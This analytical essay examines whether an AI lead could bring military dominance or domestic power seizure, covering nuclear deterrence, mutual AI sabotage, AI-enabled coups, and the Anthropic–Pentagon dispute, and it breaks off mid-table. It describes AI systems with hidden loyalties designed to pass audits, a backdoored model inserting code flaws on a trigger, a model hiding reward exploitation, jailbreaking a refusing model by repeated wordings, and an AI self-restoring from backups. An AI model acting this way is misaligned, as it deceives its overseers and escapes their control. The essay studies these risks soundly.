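The Trump administration has estimated that its planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, would take three years to build, which the essay calls generous. A leader seven months ahead of its rival in AI would have to cut that time by four fifths to finish before the rival had equally good AI. The rival could also see the construction and respond. After the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences, for example, concern about those defences seems, according to Fearon, to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop.

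### Disabling the chain of command

A cyberattack might leave an enemy's weapons intact but stop it from ordering retaliation. The attacker would need access to systems that nuclear states already keep largely separate from outside networks and could isolate further. Those systems also have backup communications, and the people in charge have designated successors.

The effects of even a successful attack might not last. Fearon expects the victim to restore its communications eventually, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that an attack on the leadership might delay a decision by minutes or hours. That delay would help an attacker mainly if it could already find the weapons. A government that feared such an attack might let junior officers or machines launch without orders, which would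 protect its deterrent but raise the risk of accidental war.

Fearon is less confident about an AI that could manipulate or extort a country's leaders. He has no countermeasure to suggest against AI mind control, though he considers the idea fanciful and expects AI propaganda to cause more division and distrust instead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes persuasion more seriously, but says that leaders with capable AI advisers could probably resist it. If so, a nuclear-armed state with poor AI would be more vulnerable than one would expect from the size of its arsenal.

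### Drones, factories and new weapons

Mass-produced autonomous weapons are central to Aschenbrenner's case for dominance. Building them requires factories, materials, energy and supply chains. An army also has to decide how to use them, train with them and protect their communications. Fearon points out that many people and organisations with conflicting interests take part in these decisions, and that a better design does not settle their disputes. He suspects that the largest military gains from AI will go to the country that best reorganises its arms industry, which may depend more on its government than on its AI models.

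The first country to use AI in its military could win battles, but even a drone army that defeated every opposing army would not stop a nuclear missile. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. If China were first to use AI for targeting, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once several countries had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. AI could also make commanders less willing to attack if they suspected an enemy had secretly broken into their systems. An army that could penetrate its enemy's systems while keeping its own secure would have a large advantage, at least briefly, but Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

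The remaining route to military dominance is a weapon that nobody has yet thought of. Pimpale distinguishes weapons that still work after an enemy learns about them from those that depend on secrecy. A state can use the first kind to make threats and may never have to fire it. Threatening to use the second kind would reveal it and let the enemy prepare, so its owner can gain from it only by using it. A secret advantage may therefore be more likely to lead to an attack.

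Nobody can prove that no such weapon exists. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be no sensible policy to discuss, and no government would be trustworthy enough to win the race. He proposes some limits on what intelligence can do. For example, it cannot predict which route a general will choose if the general decides by privately tossing a coin. Such limits rule out perfect foresight but not every new weapon. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state to gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them.

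### If deterrence only buys time

The best reply to Fearon is that he is mostly right about countermeasures, but states might not be able to build them fast enough. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, nuclear deterrence survived the Cold War partly because weapons improved slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. An intelligence explosion might produce many advances of that size in a few years.

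According to the essay, the outcome would therefore vary by country. China could probably protect its deterrent by using its own AI industry to develop countermeasures. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so its weapons might protect it only until they became obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on trade with the leading countries. If this is right, the spread of AI capability matters more to the military balance than the number of warheads.

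A leader might also get its way without attacking. It could build overwhelming conventional forces, damage a rival's industry in ways that are hard to attribute, and make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. By the logic of Fearon's auction, this is difficult whenever a demand threatens something vital, and nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far. North Korea has also survived for decades despite its weak economy, although Chinese support has helped. Gradual coercion could plausibly lead to dominance, but the leader would have to stay ahead for many years.

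AI could also change how much damage an attacker is willing to accept. As one reader of the essay commented, an AI system acting for itself could restore its copies from backups after a nuclear strike, so it might accept losing most of its hardware. Human leaders who no longer needed their citizens' work might also be more willing to risk their citizens' lives.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

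The American nuclear monopoly is one close historical test of whether a lead becomes dominance. It lasted a little over four years, from the first US atomic test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Pimpale notes that the practical American advantage lasted until the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first lacked a good way to deliver its bombs.

Some people, including Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and senior American officers, wanted to use this period to settle the contest through preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong. According to Pimpale, the idea never got past a strategy exercise. One obstacle was the likely death toll, which troubled President Eisenhower. The United States also had no more than a few dozen bombs until about 1948, and after an attack it would have had to occupy an enormous country whose army might already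 have advanced into western Europe.

The monopoly did not even give the United States reliable power to coerce. When the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in June 1948, the Americans and their allies supplied the city by air, and the blockade lasted nearly eleven months. American intelligence also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. A leader in AI might also not know how long it had to act.

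This case is strong evidence against the idea that a lead of months or years is enough by itself to bring world rule. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which Bostrom thinks could make conquest bloodless. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how well the comparison fits. The outcome also depended on who held the monopoly, and a government with fewer scruples might have chosen differently.

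The economist Kaushik Basu points out in Mint that atomic bombs were used in war only when the United States had a monopoly on them, and that nuclear restraint took hold only after other countries had the bomb. He suggests that the same may be true of AI, so the United States need not race ahead even if it cannot reach an agreement with China. But his evidence is a single case, in which the United States was already at war with Japan, and it then kept its monopoly for four years without using the bomb again. The case shows that a state may use such a weapon when its victim cannot respond in kind, but not that a monopoly usually leads to use.

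The monopoly ended because a rival learned to build the same weapon. Lawfare argues that this is the normal pattern and that AI-based capabilities will spread even faster than earlier weapons because software is easier to copy. But a rival that copies a model would still need its own factories and armies to use it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that seems about to give its owner a strategic monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they compare it to the way the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to mutual deterrence.

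Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The state would therefore have reason to intervene early. It could start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

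Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading powers, because data centres are large, visible and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost up to several hundred billion dollars in total. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They hope the resulting stand-off would delay superintelligence until governments had better ways to verify what others were doing.

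Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, since a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country that buys chips for an ordinary cloud service might also appear to be preparing a breakthrough.

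Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if the danger were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. Spies detect the danger 90 per cent of the time when it is real, and wrongly report it 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

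About two in three alarms would be false. Inspections could reduce this share, but spying on a rival to check its progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its research, so the rival has reason to resist.

The threshold for an attack is also unclear. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi notes that superintelligence is much harder to define than a nuclear bomb, and that governments have often let rivals acquire even the bomb. MAIM works only if each side believes that the other takes superintelligence seriously, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or start a total war. He also doubts that a few months of delay from sabotage would be worth much.

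Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, questions whether the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because both sides could retaliate, so neither gained by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first. In an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues, Mazarr warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

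In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies one of the main premises of the mutual sabotage proposal as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed states have much less reason to fear domination and therefore less reason to sabotage one another. They would still have reason to fear that a rival might lose control of its system, because nuclear deterrence offers little protection against an AI that does not care whether cities are destroyed.

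The alternatives to MAIM rely more on protection. Mazarr wants the United States and China to improve their intelligence gathering, avoid falling far behind, make their infrastructure more resilient and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it. But a state that hardens its data centres against attack becomes harder to stop if it tries for dominance, so its rivals may feel less safe.

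### War over an advantage that may not exist

A state can start a war because it fears a rival's future power, even if that power would never have materialised. Suppose its leaders believe there is a probability $q$ that the rival will gain a decisive advantage. Let $L$ be the loss they expect from domination, $s$ the chance that an attack now would prevent it, and $C$ the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. By this reckoning, they gain from attacking if

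$$q > \frac{C}{sL}$$

If $L$ is 100, $s$ is one half and $C$ is 20, they attack when they think the danger is more than 40 per cent likely, whatever its true probability. If covert sabotage is equally effective and $C$ is only 2, they act when they think the danger is more than 4 per cent likely. Sabotage is therefore much more likely than a missile strike, but the victim may not know where the sabotage will stop, and may retaliate.

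After workshops in 2017, RAND researchers warned about this effect. Even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles, they concluded, might make a state feel insecure enough to build more weapons or consider striking first, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Geist, who contributed to the research, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate". He thinks a perfect first strike is probably infeasible, but fears that believing in one could cause a war.

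Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a desperate state that attacked, and thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI could feel similarly desperate. A losing country might even accept heavy damage to its own AI industry if it could do more damage to the leading country's. But the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

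China might also prefer to let the Americans get there first. Mueller points out that China could copy American research and try to put it to use faster, which would make attacking American laboratories counterproductive. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of defeat. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see firm evidence. Such skepticism would make an early preventive war less likely, but governments would then first think seriously about superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

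The danger is greatest if such a moment coincides with another crisis. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a confrontation in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Taiwan is the obvious place for one, because its status is in dispute and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Deterrents that can clearly survive an attack would calm both sides, but Fearon acknowledges that building them could become a dangerous arms race.

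### Evidence that would settle the matter

Tests alone are unlikely to prove that a missile shield is good enough, so a leader who relied on one would probably be gambling on an unconfirmed estimate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a shield misses fewer than one warhead in 1,000, a country would need about 3,000 successful interceptions in a row. For fewer than one in 20,000, it would need about 60,000. Its rivals could also watch the tests and change their missiles, which would make the old results less relevant.

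A navy could learn more about detection by running an exercise in which one team uses the best available AI to find the navy's own submarines and another uses AI of the same quality to hide them. It could then repeat the exercise with the hiding team's models six or twelve months out of date. If the searchers found almost every submarine only when the hiders had older models, even a short lead would threaten deterrence. If the hiders kept escaping, Fearon's argument would be stronger. Governments would probably keep the results secret, but each could use them to decide whether its own deterrent was safe.

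The most helpful evidence would be a comparison, for each route to dominance, between the leader's breakout time and the time a rival takes to notice the breakout and deploy a countermeasure. Production records from drone, missile and sensor programmes could show whether AI is shortening breakout times from years to months. If it did so while countermeasures still took years, a lead in AI could become military dominance, even over nuclear powers.

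## Could the leaders be held to account at home?

A government that no foreign army could resist would still need people at home to carry out its orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers did not, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration.

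Refusal does not always succeed. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership replaced him and went ahead. But a ruler who replaces one general still needs another who will obey, along with thousands of soldiers, police, officials and workers. Suppose that a coup needs $n$ people who decide independently, and that each obeys with probability $c$. The chance that all of them obey is

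$$c^n$$

If a coup needs a hundred people and each is 95 per cent likely to obey, the chance that they all obey is 0.6 per cent. If machines do the work of ninety of them, the chance that the other ten all obey is 60 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently. Soldiers and officials watch each other, and many join whichever side they expect to win, so the actual chances would be different. Still, a plan that involves fewer people gives fewer of them a chance to refuse or to warn others.

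### Loyal workers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

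With such AI, leaders could replace their staff with systems that obey only them. This could begin without a plot, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to ask that military robots follow his orders. In one scenario, officials rush robots into service during a crisis. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. AI could also remove a limit on civil governments, which seldom use all their legal powers because they lack the staff. A president with unlimited AI investigators could enforce every minor tax rule against his opponents and ignore his friends' violations. Heads of state and senior officers are best placed to do these things because they already have the authority to give orders.

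A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Executives of AI companies are best placed to create such a model. An executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached the systems that an army buys. Even thorough testing by the army might miss the loyalty, because the AI that designed the systems would have built them to pass.

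Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere demonstrated a crude form of planted loyalty in 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024, and further safety training did not remove this behaviour. Forethought acknowledges that planting a sophisticated loyalty in a leading model in 2025 would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI does the work instead, colleagues no longer provide that safeguard.

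Exclusive access to the best AI would be dangerous even if armies and ministries used no AI. A few people could use it to win elections, exploit gaps in a constitution or have automated factories build a private army. If the army did use robots, the same few people could try to hack them. Developers already restrict their strongest models, and once AI does the research, most of a company's staff may have no reason to use its newest model. Executives could keep access because they run the company, and senior officials could demand it on grounds of national security.

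### Safeguards, and ways round them

Forethought wants developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or hide loyalties in other models. No single person should command enough military AI to seize power, so some orders might need approval from several senior officers, perhaps with a judicial veto. Auditors should see a model's training data and code as well as its answers. Companies should keep logs that would reveal tampering, and share strategic capabilities with legislators and auditors if they cannot safely give them to the public.

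A model that refuses unlawful orders could be a stronger check than human soldiers, because every copy of it would refuse. But a wording that got one copy to obey would work on all of them. Suppose that one wording in a hundred gets the model to obey an unlawful order. A leader who tries a hundred independent wordings on a private copy has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to every robot at once. He could not ask a general a hundred times without other people finding out. Logs of his attempts would help only if someone he did not control was reading them.

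Audits for hidden loyalties have had one encouraging trial. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors looked for the hidden aim without being told what it was, and three found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, and could not see its parameters or training data. In a real case, the auditors might also have a much weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

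Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers. This safeguard works only if the rest of the army can stop any one part of it. Suppose that each developer's systems have a 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. An army that buys from one developer has a 5 per cent chance of using disloyal systems. If it divides its forces equally among three, the chance that at least two of the three parts have disloyal systems is only 0.7 per cent. But Forethought also notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a third of the army is enough to seize power, dividing it among three developers raises the risk from 5 to 14 per cent.

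### Would people still get in the way?

Robots need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and people will probably provide most of these for a long time. A coup leader would also have to govern afterwards. Forethought replies that automation does not have to be complete, and that a leader who gained power with some human help could later replace the helpers. It also says that AI could help with an ordinary coup, of which more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, someone who controlled it could tell them all at once that the coup had broad support.

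The objection is strongest against a secret private army, because Davidson himself expects large-scale physical infrastructure to take years to build. Neighbours, suppliers and people viewing satellite images would have time to notice. The objection is much weaker against a head of state who already commands the army, because he needs no secret factories and each step towards automation could look like ordinary modernisation.

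Rival companies might also expose a hidden loyalty, opposition parties might refuse to fund a robot army, and judges might declare its use unlawful. But they would have to find out in time, and someone would have to be willing to enforce a judgment against the people who control the robots. Courts have usually relied on officials to obey them. If AI systems do the officials' work, the developers must decide beforehand whose interpretation of the law the systems will accept when a president and a court disagree.

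A leader could also capture the safeguards. He might appoint friendly auditors, declare an emergency or tell engineers to remove an AI's refusal because it interferes with national defence. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but still expects them to help. Some people would seize power only if it were easy, and safeguards might stop them. Removing transparency rules would also harm other powerful people, who could resist. Before anyone knows who will end up with the most power, they all have reason to want protection from each other.

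That last reason weakens as a transition proceeds, because a leader who was sure of winning would no longer need protection. Powerful rivals are therefore most likely to agree on safeguards while the outcome is still uncertain. Safeguards that only slightly reduce productivity would also be harder for a leader to argue against later.

### Who can overrule a company's leaders

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made the formal distribution of power there unusually clear. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the revised prospectus, describes the following arrangement:

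| Shares | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| Class F, a single share | Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% of those votes |
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

A majority of the seven decides how Founder LLC votes, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders together, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. After the sale, each founder also owns about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares, a stake that carries 1.6 per cent of the total vote, according to a second Financial Express article. The seven therefore own about 22 per cent of the Class A shares but can cast about 61 per cent of the votes if they agree.

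The trust has the power to choose most of the board. In board elections, the founders' votes count only for the remaining seats. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower.

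This structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its leaders may make decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The structure also spreads power among more people than at SpaceX, whose share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. But people outside the company have no vote, even though a superintelligence would affect them. The trust could act for them only if the trustees knew what the company's internal models were doing and could replace the board soon enough to make a difference.

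OpenAI's history shows how much a board's formal authority can depend on the support of staff. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him, including Helen Toner, lost their seats. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, though its stake at the time of the restructuring was only about 26 per cent.

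OpenAI's employees could overrule the board because the company could not function without them. If AI did their work, the board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout, but employees could no longer threaten to walk out if they objected to a chief executive's orders. The outcome of a dismissal would then depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed that day, which the company's legal documents do not determine by themselves.

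A company's leader can also gain influence inside the government. In September 2026 the Pentagon named Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is a frontier developer, one of the leaders of Project Meridian, a panel that advises on future military technology. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy. On 23 November a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. The judge has not yet decided whether the panel must open its meetings.

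### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Forethought suggested that developers could restrain governments by writing limits into their contracts, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested that idea in 2026.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the facts both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out two military uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor technically block a use. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario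 Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. He also said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk under two laws.

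Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and has so far won in one. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused one of the two laws. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the D.C. Circuit applied, covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The wider ban remains blocked, but the department can still exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts.

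The two courts disagreed about why the department acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court found that the department had acted because contract talks failed, and that its fears about Claude were reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at another agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. But Amodei had said in February that Anthropic never objected to particular operations. Claude's refusals happened because the other agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

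At the hearing in May, judges in the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability alone could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, so the same reasoning would apply to every supplier. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required evidence of malicious intent.

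Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

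According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits in the court record. The article also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

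The department has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, so if companies could veto military decisions, unelected people would partly control the army. Lin did not dispute that the department could choose another supplier. In March, her court had said in its *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that it was not the court's role to decide whether a company or the department should determine which uses are safe.

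The dispute suggests that a contract is a weak restraint on a government that can buy elsewhere. A company can refuse to take part, but it can't stop the use it objects to unless its competitors refuse as well. The appeals court's ruling also makes refusing riskier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. Anthropic refused and still completed a record share sale, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might not survive the same treatment.

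The courts restrained the government, but slowly. Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March but did not rule on them fully until late August. In a rapid transition, a developer could train several generations of AI during a lawsuit of that length.

### Power in good hands

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her whenever he likes, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as his mood lasts. Citizens who could not vote out, sue or disobey a leader with an obedient AI workforce would be in a similar position, even if the leader governed well and they were rich, safe and able to say what they liked.

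Someone who cares only about results also has reason to object to an unchecked ruler. Even a well-meaning ruler makes mistakes, and people who depend on his favour have little reason to point them out. His good intentions may also fade, or his successors may not share them. If an unchecked ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning to serious abuse, the chance of this happening is about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred.

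In the past, a dictator's death gave his country a chance to change course. Forethought warns that AI could remove that chance by preserving a coup leader's goals and pursuing them far into the future. William MacAskill calls this danger "value lock-in" and discusses it at length in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In 1700 most governments accepted slavery. If one of them had been able to fix its values permanently, with enforcers that never died or changed their minds, abolitionists could not have won there. People today have no better reason to think their moral views are complete than people did in 1700.

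Safeguards against coups can cause a mild version of the same problem. An AI system that always enforced the law would have enforced segregation laws, which changed partly because people broke them. Rules that protect elections and courts are safer to entrench than rules that fix particular policies, because elections and courts let people correct earlier decisions.

One argument for some concentration draws on Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If superhuman AI could design a pandemic for anyone who asked, giving everyone access would be a dangerous way to prevent tyranny. Fewer projects would also mean fewer targets for theft. Forethought partly accepts this argument and advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

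A government could keep a dangerous model in one guarded building without putting one person in charge of it, by requiring a judge, a legislature and several rival officials to agree on its use. Getting their approval would take time in an emergency, as supporters of stronger leadership rightly worry. Republican Rome dealt with this problem by appointing dictators for up to six months. The limit held for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar ignored it, each with an army more loyal to him than to Rome. A time limit on emergency powers over AI would have the same weakness if the systems obeyed the person whose term was ending.

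### Counting the people who could refuse

The old restraint on leaders depends on how many people they still need, which companies and armies could measure. A developer could tell its auditors how many employees can use its newest internal model without monitoring, and how many would have to cooperate to change the model's loyalties without leaving a record. An army could report how many people must act before an autonomous unit fires. Forethought's warning would be much more convincing if these numbers fell from hundreds to a handful and no new checks replaced the people.

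Governments could also test the replacements. Independent teams might spend weeks trying to persuade a military model to arrest legislators, using AI to help write legal excuses. Other teams could hide loyalties in some models but not others, then give all of them to auditors whose own AI was a year out of date. If the auditors found nearly every hidden loyalty and seldom flagged an unaltered model, outsiders could probably oversee a company whose AI was well ahead of theirs.

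The Anthropic case may show whether suppliers can keep their own limits. Congress could reduce the reliance on suppliers by writing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden, and the Pentagon could not avoid the rules by changing supplier. The protection from such a law would depend on whether the military's AI systems, and the people still working beside them, refused orders to break it.

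## Why those who decide may accept more risk than those exposed

Even leaders whom voters, courts or shareholders could remove might take risks that most of the people exposed would refuse. This can happen when the leaders are careful and well informed, because two people who agree on how likely a disaster is can still disagree about whether to go ahead if one of them stands to gain more.

### One decision, two thresholds

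Suppose that building a superintelligence causes a disaster with probability $p$. A person gains $G$ if it succeeds, loses $W$ if it fails, and stays as she is if nobody builds it. On average she gains from going ahead if $(1-p)G$ is greater than $pW$, which means

$$p < \frac{G}{G+W}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a developer values the wealth, fame and influence he expects from success at ten times what he would lose in a disaster, so he accepts any risk of disaster below 91 per cent. A citizen who expects cheaper goods and better medicine values success at half of what she would lose, so she accepts any risk below 33 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, he goes ahead and she objects, although both would die in the disaster.

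The citizen's threshold falls quickly if she expects to gain less from success. If success is worth a tenth of what she would lose, her threshold is 9 per cent, and if it is worth a hundredth, her threshold is 1 per cent.

People may also refuse to risk the end of humanity for any prize. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that some Manhattan Project physicists feared an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a project leader, first thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any such risk. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued.

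Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy". The physicists were mainly unsure whether their model of the explosion was right, and bomb designers' models were sometimes wrong. One early hydrogen bomb test produced two and a half times the expected yield because its designers had overlooked how an isotope in the fuel would behave. Compton could at least base his calculations on well-tested physics. AI developers have nothing comparable, so a strict limit on risk would restrain them only if somebody else checked their estimates.

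### Racing against other developers

Competition can push developers past even their own risk thresholds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first AI, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

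A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures its enmity towards rivals. If $e$ is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all teams choose the same $s$. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe by $\varepsilon$. No team gains from changing its choice when these effects balance:

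$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster is then $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions in this model is that they slow a team down, so all the risk comes from competition. With five teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ equal to 1, each team does a fifth as well as it would if all five chose complete safety.

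Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. When $e$ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| $\mu$ | Teams | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
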